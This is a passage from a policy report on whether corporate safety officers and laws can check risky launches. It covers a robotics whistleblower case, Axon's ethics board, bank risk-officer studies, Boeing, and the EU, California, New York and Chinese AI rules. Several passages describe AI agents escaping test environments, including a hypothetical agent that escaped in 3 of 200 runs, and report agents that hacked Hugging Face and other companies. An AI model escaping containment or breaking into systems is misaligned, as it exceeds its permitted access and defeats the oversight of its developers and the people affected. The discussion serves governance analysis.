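DDG sets out the three protections in California law that Gruendel relies on. The first forbids employers to retaliate against employees for disclosing information they reasonably believe is evidence of a legal violation. The second covers complaints about working conditions. If an employer dismisses someone within 90 days of such a complaint, the court presumes retaliation unless the employer rebuts it. The third, a rule made by judges, lets people sue if they lose their jobs for upholding an important public interest, such as preventing serious injuries at work.

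The 90-day presumption could help Gruendel considerably. The period would go back to early June, so it would cover any complaints he made about working conditions after the July tests. Figure, which has already given two reasons for dismissing him, would then have to give a convincing one. An employer can avoid the presumption by waiting until the 91st day, but the employee can still try to prove retaliation in other ways.

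The first protection has a larger gap, because a product can be dangerous without being illegal. Gruendel's warnings about employees standing beside the robots fit this protection well, since employers have legal duties to protect their workers. His warnings about future customers fit less easily, because Figure had not yet sold them a robot. A safety officer at an AI developer could face the same problem if a model met every legal requirement but was good at helping people plan attacks. Some newer AI laws specifically protect such warnings.

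Technical standards only partly address how makers of humanoid robots should manage safety. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes ISO 10218 for industrial robots and ISO 13482 for personal care robots. Both are generally voluntary unless a law or a customer's contract requires them. They cover how to find and reduce hazards, but they do not require a named safety officer or specify who in the company must have the power to stop a launch.

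Humanoids also don't fit these standards well. When someone presses the emergency stop, an arm bolted to a factory floor can stay where it is, but a robot on two legs may fall on the person who pressed the button. ISO therefore began work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that have to keep their balance. If a standard included a clear test for this, a safety officer could show a chief engineer the test results rather than rely on personal judgement.

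Even if Gruendel wins completely, that alone would not make Figure's robots safer, because he is asking for lost wages, damages and penalties, not for the emergency stop or the old safety plan. Figure raised more than $1 billion in 2025, so compensating one engineer is unlikely to change its plans, though bad publicity might. Gruendel could challenge his dismissal only after it happened, whereas directors at Meta can block the dismissal of its privacy officers.

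Other employees may not get a public hearing, because many American companies have their staff agree to take disputes to private arbitration. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Manager Must Arbitrate Reprisal Claim Over Sex Bias Reports* (2025) concerns a former Meta employee who tried to stay in court under a 2022 federal law that exempts sexual harassment disputes from arbitration. The judge refused because the employee had not adequately alleged any harassment. A safety officer who complained only about a robot could not use that exemption. If Gruendel had been limited to arbitration, the public might never have heard about the impact tests.

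### Axon's ethics board and the Taser drone

Axon's AI ethics board had 12 members, including academics, lawyers, activists and former police officers. Axon often took their advice. The board persuaded it not to put facial recognition on its body cameras and to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media. According to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), serving on the board also let members tell the public what police suppliers were planning.

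For more than a year, the board considered whether Axon should run a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. Police would use them only where they might save an officer from having to fire a gun. In spring 2022, the board voted 8–4 against the trial. The members knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also specified the controls the trial would need, and they began writing a public report.

On June 2, less than ten days after a gunman killed children and teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a much bigger plan to develop Taser-armed drones for schools and other public places. Cameras and AI would watch for attacks. Fortune (2022) reported that a drone could ram an attacker if the Taser failed to stop them. The ethics board had never considered using the drones against mass shooters. In The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed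 Drones* (2023), the board's chair, Barry Friedman, said he had "begged" Smith to consult the board first, as its operating principles required.

Smith thought the drone could save lives and said the idea should be part of the public debate about school safety, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). Axon later estimated that police could probably have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57% of fatal police shootings. It did not share the analysis behind that figure, and the drone might not have worked in those cases. Still, if the estimate is even roughly right, there was a serious argument for the original trial. Smith could have made that argument to the board and waited for its answer about schools.

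Nine members resigned on June 6. Only eight had voted against the trial, so at least one who resigned must have supported it. This suggests Smith's decision to bypass the board, or the size of the new plan, mattered more to some members than their view of armed drones in general. One of the nine was Miles Brundage, who later led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team. Axon halted the project the same day (Balsamo, 2022, *Company halts plans for Taser drone*).

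### What replaced the board

In September 2022, Axon set up an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council of academics and community leaders. An Axon executive vice president leads the council, which advises on "a limited number of products per year". A year later, The Markup could find no public reports or operating principles from the council. Axon would not make council members available for interviews or say whether it had asked the council about armed drones.

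By then, Axon was exploring the idea again. In April 2023, it wrote of future robots with "less-lethal" equipment, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker. In September, it told The Markup that the Taser drone was at an early stage and that it had nothing for sale. The former members had published a report that January recommending that a human always decide whether a drone uses force and that local lawmakers approve the drone's use. They could no longer ask Axon for the test results that would show whether the drone was accurate enough.

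### An employee and an advisory board

Gruendel knew far more about Figure's robots than the ethics board did about Axon's plans for schools. He could run tests, talk to frightened colleagues and notice that a part was missing, while the board could examine only what Axon brought to it. But the board's members had other careers, so they could resign without losing their livelihoods. When nine well-known experts resigned together, they attracted immediate attention. Axon's project stopped within four days of Smith's announcement, whereas Gruendel's dispute became public only after he had lost his job.

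Axon's board probably had more influence while the company still wanted its approval and its members could still threaten to resign. Once most of them had left, Smith was free to choose a quieter replacement. The three who stayed would have had difficulty continuing the old board's work even if Axon had kept the board.

A company could combine the two roles by letting its safety officer take serious disputes to an outside board. The board could question the officer in private and publish its advice before a launch. At Figure, such a board could have asked Adcock why he had not answered a warning about permanent injuries. The board would need a contractual right to the test results and enough time to examine them, because Axon had promised to consult its board and Smith still made his announcement first.

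## What banks and Boeing show about risk officers

Lawsuits and resignations tend to involve companies where something has already gone wrong, so they cannot show how often a safety officer prevents harm. Banks provide better evidence because many have a chief risk officer, they publish their losses, and the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 tested them all at about the same time. Researchers have reported mixed findings, including that banks with strong risk officers lost less, that banks with risk officers bought more of the riskiest investments, and that forcing banks to appoint them made no difference. Boeing created a safety committee and appointed a chief safety officer after two fatal crashes, but it later delivered an airliner with missing bolts.

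### Banks with stronger risk management

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed US companies that own banks and together held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009, they built an index of the strength of each company's risk management from six measures. Four measured whether the company had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was an executive, whether the officer was among the company's five best-paid people, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two measured whether the board's risk committee had an independent director with financial experience and whether it met more often than average.

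They compared the index with tail risk, which they defined as the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Tail risk averaged 4.7% across the banks. When a bank's index was one standard deviation higher, its tail risk the following year was 5.4% to 13.2% lower, depending on the statistical model. For a bank with average tail risk, that means its shares would have fallen by about 4.1% to 4.4% on those days instead of 4.7%. The improvement is modest, but it held when they compared each bank with itself in other years.

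Differences in some other measures were larger during the crisis. Banks with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns in 2007 and 2008, and an index one standard deviation higher was associated with 10.6% lower tail risk. Ellul and Yerramilli warned against applying the crisis figures to ordinary years.

The risk officer may not have been the main reason some banks had lower tail risk and a smaller share of bad loans during the crisis. When the researchers separated the officer's relative pay from the quality of the board committee, both outcomes were associated mainly with the committee's quality. Pay is also only a rough measure of power, and the index did not include the officer's reporting line or any right to stop a trade.

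### Reporting to the board or to the chief executive

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, directly examined the chief risk officer's reporting line. They used 2006 data on 372 US banks and compared the banks' share returns from July 2007 to December 2008. Having a chief risk officer among the top executives made no significant difference to returns.

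The researchers could establish whom the risk officer reported to at 85 of the larger banks, whose shares lost 26% on average. After adjusting for size, capital and other differences, they found that banks whose risk officer reported to the board did about 24 percentage points better than the comparison group, while those whose officer reported to the chief executive did about 28 points worse. Aebi and colleagues attributed this to a conflict of interest, since a chief executive who wants growth may neglect an officer who wants to limit it.

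These effects are very large, but they come from very few banks. Only seven of the 85 had a risk officer who reported to the board, and six had one who reported to the chief executive. Unusual luck at two or three of them could have changed the result considerably.

The comparison group also makes the second finding puzzling, because it included banks with no chief risk officer and banks whose head of risk reported to someone below the chief executive, often the finance chief. If seniority protects a bank, banks whose risk officers reported to the chief executive should have done better than these. Perhaps those six chief executives used their risk officers to support expansion, or perhaps their banks were already in riskier businesses.

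The same study suggests that a risk committee has to meet often to be useful. In one of its models, having a committee was associated with returns about 31 points lower, but each meeting a year was associated with returns about 5 points higher. At those rates, a committee would have to meet six or seven times a year before its bank had higher returns than a bank without one. The average committee met about four times a year.

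### Risk officers and risky derivatives

*The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) found that risk officers could increase the risks banks took. It examined the derivatives held by the 157 largest US banks from 1995 to 2010. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a share price or a borrower's ability to repay. According to a University of Toronto summary, banks with a chief risk officer made substantially more use of the riskiest kinds, such as credit derivatives and privately negotiated options and swaps, but not of safer kinds such as futures.

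JPMorgan, for example, promoted a chief risk officer in 2002, and its credit derivatives grew more than twentyfold by 2008. This is weak evidence by itself because the whole credit derivatives market grew enormously in those years. The comparison across 157 banks is stronger evidence, but a bank that already planned to trade more derivatives would have had good reason to hire someone who understood them.

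The researchers offered two explanations. The first is that risk officers were trying to maximise profit for a given amount of risk. Risk managers had lost influence during the boom of the 1990s, when few people feared a disaster, and they won it back by promising to do this. Derivatives looked like a good way to keep that promise. An officer with this aim might approve a dangerous trade because the expected return was high enough.

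The second explanation is that managers on the trading desks may have policed themselves less after the appointment because someone senior was responsible for risk. Pernell and her colleagues called this "organizational licensing". If they are right, the bank is worse off unless the new officer prevents more risk than the traders add by relaxing.

*Risk Management at Crunch Time*, a study of risk officers in banks, found that some risk departments wanted to influence major decisions, while others wanted the bank to use risk measurements when judging its units' performance. The index used by Ellul and Yerramilli would give two equally powerful officers the same score even if one restrained traders and the other encouraged them.

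### The problem of careful firms

A bank with cautious leaders may both hire a strong risk officer and avoid risky loans. It will then lose less than other banks even if the officer has no effect.

Suppose there are 100 banks. Fifty are cautious and have a 2% chance of failing in a crisis, and fifty are aggressive and have a 10% chance. Forty of the cautious banks appoint strong risk officers, but only ten of the aggressive ones do. Even if the officers have no effect, the fifty banks with strong officers will have an average failure rate of 3.6%, compared with 8.4% for the others. Someone who looked only at those averages would conclude that strong officers cut failures by more than half.

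Some evidence suggests that this happens. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with high tail risk during the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management in the following decade, and did not strengthen it more than other banks did. A bank's attitude to risk seems fairly stable, and may shape both its investments and its choice of officer. Bushman, Davidson and colleagues (2017) linked that attitude to chief executives, finding weaker risk management and higher tail risk at banks led by people they classed as materialistic.

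The bias can also run the other way, because a company may appoint a risk officer when it is already in trouble. Research by Robert Hoyt and André Liebenberg on 26 US companies, described in *CROs mean more debt, says study*, suggested that a new chief risk officer might be a sign of weakness. If such companies later do badly, the officer may get the blame for problems that predate the appointment.

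Ellul and Yerramilli tried to address this problem by predicting each bank's index from how much the indexes of other banks of similar size had risen after 1998. A bank cannot choose what its peers do, so this should remove much of the influence of its own caution. The link between a higher index and lower tail risk remained. But banks of similar size may also have other things in common, such as closer attention from regulators, so the method only reduces the doubt.

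### When the law forced banks to appoint them

A law that makes reluctant banks appoint risk officers is a better test. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed US banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee of directors, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. According to *Causal impact of risk oversight function on bank risk*, an early version of a study by Balasubramanyan, Daniel, Haubrich and Naveen, the committee had to be separate from other committees, meet at least quarterly and have an independent chair. All its members had to understand risk management, and at least one had to be an expert.

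The researchers compared banks that had to change to meet the requirements with banks that already met them, before and after the change. They also compared banks just above the $10 billion threshold with banks just below it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023) reports 120 versions of the analysis, covering share price swings, tail risk, the chance of default, derivatives and bad loans. Risk fell significantly in 3%, about as often as one might expect by chance, rose significantly in 14%, and did not change significantly in the other 83%. The published version, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (2024), found no evidence that either the committee or the officer affected risk.

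This study separates cause from selection better than the others, but it tests only what happens when a bank that did not want a risk officer or committee has to have one. Such a bank can appoint someone weak. There were also too few banks near the $50 billion threshold to test the officer requirement in the second way. The data end in 2018, so the years after the change include no banking crisis like that of 2008, and a good risk officer should make the most difference in such a crisis.

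Lower risk may also be the wrong measure of a risk committee's value. In *Why do bank boards have risk committees?*, Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2021) likewise found that setting up a committee did not reduce a bank's risk on average. They argued that a committee could still be valuable because it helps the board oversee risk, and that a bank that understands its risks better may reasonably decide to take more of them. That makes sense for shareholders, who receive the profits, but is less reassuring for people outside the company, who may share the losses.

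Another later study, *Risk governance*, supports the view that what directors do matters more than whether a post exists. It found that bank performance and tail risk were strongly associated with whether the board set a "risk appetite", the amount of risk it is willing to accept. Like most of the earlier work, it compares banks that chose different practices, so the results may also reflect how careful the banks already were.

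The findings are compatible if the title of chief risk officer has little effect by itself. A powerful officer who wants to prevent disasters, and has active directors to turn to, probably reduces large losses somewhat. An equally powerful officer who wants higher returns may increase those losses, and one appointed only to satisfy a regulator may have no effect on them. The evidence that the first kind of officer reduces losses is weaker than the headline figures make it seem, because no study has randomly assigned strong officers to banks.

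Individual failures do not show whether risk officers make banks safer. Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023, had no chief risk officer for much of 2022, as Banking Dive noted. But JPMorgan had both a risk officer and a board risk committee when it lost about $6 billion on trades in 2012. Under rules that US regulators proposed under the Dodd-Frank Act, chief risk officers at the largest banks would report to both the risk committee and the chief executive, according to Bank Director's *Do risk committees and chief risk officers make banks safer*. The officer would then have direct access to directors while staying involved in daily decisions.

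### Boeing's safety officer and the missing bolts

Boeing's board created its Aerospace Safety Committee in August 2019, after two crashes of the company's 737 MAX airliner killed 346 people. In January 2021, Boeing appointed Mike Delaney, a senior engineer, as its first chief aerospace safety officer. The committee and the new position gave Boeing roughly the structure that the bank studies would support.

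On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after it left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the four bolts meant to hold the panel in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel so that others could repair rivets, but they made no record of it, so no inspector knew to check the bolts. The investigators blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers, and criticised the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator.

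Delaney and the directors could have asked how often workers removed parts without recording it, and sent auditors to compare the paperwork with the aircraft, though nobody could have expected them to inspect individual bolts. Microsoft's joint safety board with OpenAI had a similar weakness, because it could not review a launch that nobody reported.

An expert panel that the FAA convened in 2023, on the orders of Congress, published its review of Boeing's safety culture in February 2024. The panel interviewed more than 250 people and read over 4,000 pages of company documents. Its findings describe conditions in which a mistake like the missing bolts can go unnoticed, though it did not investigate the bolts themselves. Senior managers and other staff saw the company's commitment to safety differently. Boeing's safety procedures changed often and confused employees, some of whom did not know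 which of several systems to use to report a problem. The panel also doubted that those systems protected people who spoke up.

The panel's findings on independence concerned Boeing employees who check aircraft on the FAA's behalf. Boeing pays them, but they are supposed to apply the regulator's standards, and an aircraft may need their approval before it can leave. Boeing had reorganised their management to protect them from pressure. The panel thought this had helped but had left opportunities for retaliation, particularly through pay and the rankings that decide whom Boeing lays off first.

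In September 2025, the FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million against Boeing for safety violations between September 2023 and February 2024. The agency said a Boeing employee had pressed one of these checkers to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, although the checker had decided that the aircraft did not meet the standards. A required signature gives a checker strong formal power, but their ability to use it depends on whether they can annoy their colleagues without suffering for it.

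By the start of 2026, much of the change at Boeing had come from outside the safety office. Kelly Ortberg replaced Dave Calhoun as chief executive in August 2024. The FAA limited 737 MAX production to 38 aircraft a month after the blowout and kept that limit until October 2025, when it raised it to 42. The FAA also began letting Boeing issue some of its own airworthiness certificates again, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors. In December 2025, Boeing bought most of Spirit AeroSystems, which built the 737's fuselage, and so gained direct control over more of the manufacturing.

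The production limit gave Boeing's managers a commercial reason to fix the factory, since they could not increase production until the regulator was satisfied. Later improvements would be hard to credit to the safety officer or the committee, because many other things changed at the same time.

### What applies to AI companies

AI companies should be cautious about applying the numbers from banking to themselves. A study of 372 banks can adjust for differences in size and capital, but too few companies build the most capable AI models to allow similar adjustments, and each organises its safety staff differently. If the company with the strongest safety officer has the fewest accidents, luck or a cautious chief executive could explain it. Success also has to be measured differently, because share prices reflect shareholders' losses, while much of the harm from a dangerous model could fall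 on other people.

Banks have years of data on loans that went bad, so a risk officer can compare a forecast with what happened. Self-driving car companies have similar records of crashes, but AI developers mostly lack such data. However, the 2008 financial crisis showed that data from good years can mislead. Many banks had detailed records of mortgage losses but too little experience of nationwide falls in house prices.

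Banks and Boeing are also more open to outside inspection than AI developers. Bank supervisors can demand records and question staff, and the FAA has inspectors in Boeing's factories. AI developers mostly decide what outsiders see, as Anthropic did when it redacted much of METR's evidence on the pace of its research. An AI safety officer therefore has less outside support than a bank's risk officer. If a bank's chief executive ignores the risk officer's warning, an examiner may later find the memo and ask why.

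The finding on reporting lines applies more directly, though it rests on thirteen banks. Chief executives of banks and AI developers both gain from growth that a risk officer may want to slow. In 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under a research executive, which is further from the board than the reporting line associated with the worst returns in Aebi and colleagues' sample. The bank study cannot show that OpenAI's structure will fail, but it is a reason to give the head of safety a regular private meeting with directors.

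Organisational licensing may be an even greater danger at an AI company, where researchers know that a safety team will test a model later. The company could reduce this danger by keeping the product team responsible for accidents its system causes, and by counting the serious faults the safety team finds that the builders should have caught. If that number rises after the company appoints a chief safety officer, the builders may have started relying on the safety team to find faults.

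Boeing's experience also suggests checking the pay of the people who sign off on launches. An AI company could compare raises, promotions and layoffs between testers who have objected to a launch and those who have not, and give the results to a board committee. With only a few dozen testers, the figures would not prove retaliation, but directors could ask about each case. The company could start collecting this data now, without waiting for an accident or until there are enough AI developers for a statistical study.

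## Laws that require a responsible person or a committee

The European Union, California, New York and China all have rules on how AI developers organise safety work internally, but none gives a chief safety officer a veto over a launch. The EU comes closest to requiring a chief safety officer, in a voluntary code. China requires some organisations to have an ethics committee, which must approve certain projects. California makes large developers publish their internal arrangements and protects some staff who report dangers. New York has passed a similar law that takes effect on January 1, 2027.

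A hypothetical developer with $20 billion in annual revenue trains its models in California, runs a research laboratory in Shanghai and sells worldwide. Its new agent is due to launch on Monday. The agent broke out of its test environment in 3 of 200 test runs, and the head of safety wants six more weeks to find out why. The chief executive thinks the risk is small enough to accept. Under the company's rules, the head of safety can only advise the chief executive, who makes the decision, so the launch would go ahead if no outside rules applied.

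### The EU's Commitment 8

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to control "systemic risks", which are large-scale harms such as help with biological weapons or AI that escapes human control. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission (2025) published in July 2025, gives them one way to show that they comply. In Commitment 8 of its safety and security chapter, companies promise to define who is responsible for these risks "across all levels of the organisation".

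The code allows different structures, but a company that adopts the one it describes is presumed to comply. In that structure, a board committee or another suitable independent body oversees how the company manages the risks. The executives whose work creates the risks, such as the head of research or the head of product, are responsible for them and handle the response to serious incidents. They assign narrower duties to the managers below them. This structure should make it harder for a product team to leave safety to others.

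At least one other senior executive supports and monitors this work and carries out risk assessments. The code suggests a chief risk officer or a vice president for the safety framework. This executive "must not also be responsible for the Signatory's core business activities" that may produce the risk, such as research and product development. Someone such as the head of internal audit assures the board that the arrangement is adequate. Smaller companies can use a simpler version without the rule separating the monitoring executive from research and products.

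OpenAI's structure would fit this model poorly. Its head of safety systems reports to Mia Glaese, who could not be the monitoring executive because she is responsible for both research and safety. OpenAI may have given that role to someone outside research, or it may meet the commitment another way. Anthropic would have a similar problem if it relied on its Responsible Scaling Officer for monitoring, because both people known to have held that post were also senior technical executives.

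Commitment 8 also requires directors and senior executives to oversee whether the people responsible have enough staff, money, information and computing power. At the imagined company, 3 escapes in 200 runs is a rate of 1.5%, but with so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.3% to 4%. If the head of safety had enough computing power for 2,000 runs and saw 30 escapes, the plausible range would narrow to about 1% to 2%.

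Companies also promise to promote a "healthy risk culture". The code's examples of this include anonymous surveys showing that staff are comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks. The code does not, however, require a company to get the board's consent before dismissing the monitoring executive.

### What the code changes on Monday

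According to the European Commission text of the code, a company may proceed with a launch only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable, using criteria it has already set and a safety margin. The code does not specify who decides this, so the chief executive could still overrule the head of safety.

The company must, however, write a report that justifies in detail why it accepted the risks and describes how it decided to proceed. It normally sends the report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, by the time the model goes on sale. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days later, but it must send an interim version with the justification without delay.

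The code does not expressly require the company to report that its head of safety objected, but a description of the decision that left this out would be seriously incomplete. The company must also keep track of its key decisions in case the AI Office asks about them. If the agent later broke into another company's computers, the developer would have five days from learning of its model's involvement to send an initial report. Investigators could then compare the justification with the head of safety's warning. A chief executive who knows this may decide that a better answer is worth waiting six weeks for.

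### Who signed, and what changed in August 2026

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Euronews (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign because it thought the code would hold back innovation, and that it accused Europe of "heading down the wrong path on AI". Meta must still obey the AI Act, but it can propose its own way of complying, so it does not have to follow Commitment 8.

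According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission gained its enforcement powers over these companies on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, get access to models, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for refusing information or access is €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* If a company offers to fix a systemic risk during talks with the Commission, the Commission can make that offer legally binding. For example, it could hold a developer to a promise to move its monitoring executive out of research.

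The AI Office started quickly, sending its first formal questions on August 24, with extra ones for companies whose models pose systemic risks (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It also has a confidential channel for whistleblowers (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The head of safety at the imagined company could use this channel to report a suspected breach of the AI Act, but a disagreement over whether 1.5% is too high might not count as a breach.

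By early December, the Commission was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had hacked Hugging Face and three other companies. Formal investigations could open that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). They would be an early test of whether the AI Office examines only what the agents did or also who inside the companies knew of the danger and whether anyone could have stopped the tests.

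The AI Office may not have the staff to check very often whether companies' safety reports are true, which takes much longer than reading them. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people. A panel of 60 outside experts supports the office. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reported that legal experts questioned how far the EU's powers extend when models escape from tests.

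### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first state law written specifically for frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature argued that greater transparency could make developers more accountable, and most of the law is based on that idea.

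The California Legislature requires a large developer to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the company assesses catastrophic risks, how it reviews those assessments when deciding whether to release a model, and what internal governance ensures that staff follow the process. When the company assesses catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, it must also send a summary to the state.

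The law does not require a company to have a chief safety officer or prescribe the officer's powers. A developer could comply by publishing a framework in which its chief executive makes every decision alone, but it must follow the framework it publishes. If the imagined company had promised not to launch any model without the head of safety's signature, Monday's launch would break the law. Because it promised only to hear the officer's advice, the chief executive can hear it and launch anyway.

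A company that gives its safety officer a written veto takes on a legal risk that its competitors can avoid, so its lawyers have a reason to keep its promises modest. Customers and investors can push for stronger promises by asking why the company's officer has less power than a rival's, but only because the frameworks are public.

Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. In the earlier example, waiting cost the company $50 million, while launching early had an expected loss of $20 million. A $1 million penalty, even if it were certain, would raise that loss only to $21 million. The largest EU fine for a company with $20 billion in turnover is $600 million. A 5% chance of that fine would add $30 million to the expected loss, making launching early as costly as waiting.

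### What California offers the head of safety

SB 53 gives a chief safety officer more protection as a whistleblower than authority as a decision-maker. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which clearly includes a head of safety. According to the law firm Steptoe, these employees must have "reasonable cause to believe" that their information concerns a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety. They can report it to the attorney general, federal authorities or a superior, and the company may not punish them for doing so.

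This partly closes the gap that Robert Gruendel faced at Figure, because a warning can be protected even if the danger is not illegal. The danger must still be catastrophic, which under SB 53 means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A head of safety who feared that the agent would delete customers' files would have to rely on California's older whistleblower laws. So would a salesperson who saw the test results, because assessing risk is not part of their job.

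SB 53 also requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous way to report such dangers internally. Directors and officers receive the reports and the company's responses at least once a quarter, which could be too late if a launch is three days away. The head of safety would do better to contact a director at once, but the law does not require the director to reply before the launch.

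If the company dismissed the officer after the warning, the officer could sue. Once the officer had shown that the warning contributed to the dismissal, the company would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the officer anyway. This is hard to prove, especially for a company that had recently praised the officer's work.

### New York's RAISE Act

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have required developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. Later amendments probably removed that requirement. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amendments align the act with California's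 law, which has no such requirement.

Some doubt remains because, as MultiState reported, the negotiators replaced much of the text with California's wording but kept several important provisions from the original. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final version has no outside audits or whistleblower protections and sets lower fines than first proposed, but still requires companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

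If the launch is in December 2026, New York's law therefore changes nothing for the imagined company on Monday. After January 1, 2027, the company would have to report a serious incident quickly, but the law would give its head of safety little new help in preventing one. An officer in New York would also lack the specific protection that SB 53 gives to colleagues in California.

The state could still require a named officer. The amendments give the New York Department of Financial Services broad power to write and enforce rules under the act. The department has experience supervising a similar post, because it already makes the banks and insurers it regulates appoint a chief information security officer, who must report to the board in writing. But developers might challenge a rule that restored a requirement the legislature had removed.

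### China's ethics committees

China puts more weight on committees than on individual officers. Its 2023 *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, require every organisation doing research that could raise ethical problems to set up an ethics review committee. Reviews are compulsory, for example, for work on AI models that can sway public opinion and on largely autonomous decision-making systems that could put lives at risk.

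A committee needs at least seven members, including experts in technology, ethics and law, and some must come from outside the organisation. Researchers apply to the committee before they start work. At least five members must attend the meeting, and two-thirds of those present must agree to approve a project. If a committee has seven members and all attend, approval takes five votes, so three members can block a project. The committee also checks approved projects, usually at least once a year, and can suspend or end them. For the most sensitive topics, a government body arranges a second review by other experts.

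In March 2026, China's industry ministry and nine other government departments adopted separate measures for AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)*, and published them in early April. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* describes the established Chinese approach as making institutions mainly responsible for reviewing themselves. The science ministry coordinates the wider system, while the industry ministry and others supervise AI, according to SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development*.

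The 2025 draft of China's trial AI ethics measures would have let companies outsource the review instead of creating their own committee, according to CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*. That would help a small start-up that could not find seven suitable people, but it might also let a company look for a lenient reviewer. *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines* (Zhu, 2026) reports that the final measures single out several kinds of work, including systems that merge humans and machines in ways that significantly affect people's behaviour, mental state or health.

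If the Shanghai laboratory had developed the imagined company's agent, the head of safety could report the escapes to the laboratory's ethics committee. The committee could suspend the project even if the chief executive disagreed. No body under the EU, California or New York rules has an explicit right to do this. But the rules governing the committee mainly concern research and development, and if it approved the project a year ago, it might not meet again before the launch. The agent might also not be on the list for special review, since a coding tool that escapes from a test does not obviously endanger human life.

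The company also sets up the committee and chooses its members, so most may be employees whose careers depend on the people they are judging. CSET describes the draft's purpose as ensuring that AI neither endangers lives nor undermines the social order led by the Communist Party. A committee with both tasks could block a harmless chatbot over its political answers and spend little time on an agent that escapes.

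### The bills before Congress

It is not clear that any of the AI bills and drafts before the US Congress in late 2026 would require companies to have a chief safety officer. The provisions that have drawn the most attention concern outside checks on companies and the future of state laws.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the 269-page text would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. An auditor could ask the imagined company's head of safety about the escapes, but if the last audit was in October, the launch would be over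 before the next one.

The draft that senators were negotiating in September would go further. It would let the government stop a release and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that it would also create a duty of care and let the commerce secretary request proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Such a duty would give the head of safety's advice more weight, even without mentioning the post, because a company that ignored a written warning from its own expert would find it hard to prove that it had acted reasonably.

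Two other proposals are the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) and an outline for AI safety legislation that three House members released on November 19 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, thought the act could become the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI. Any proposal that does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027 will have to start again.

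Congress could override state law and remove a protection for safety officers without replacing it. A head of safety in California would lose the whistleblower rights in SB 53 if a federal law overrode the whole act, but might keep them if it overrode only the duties to publish and report.

### Whether a mandate produces more than paperwork

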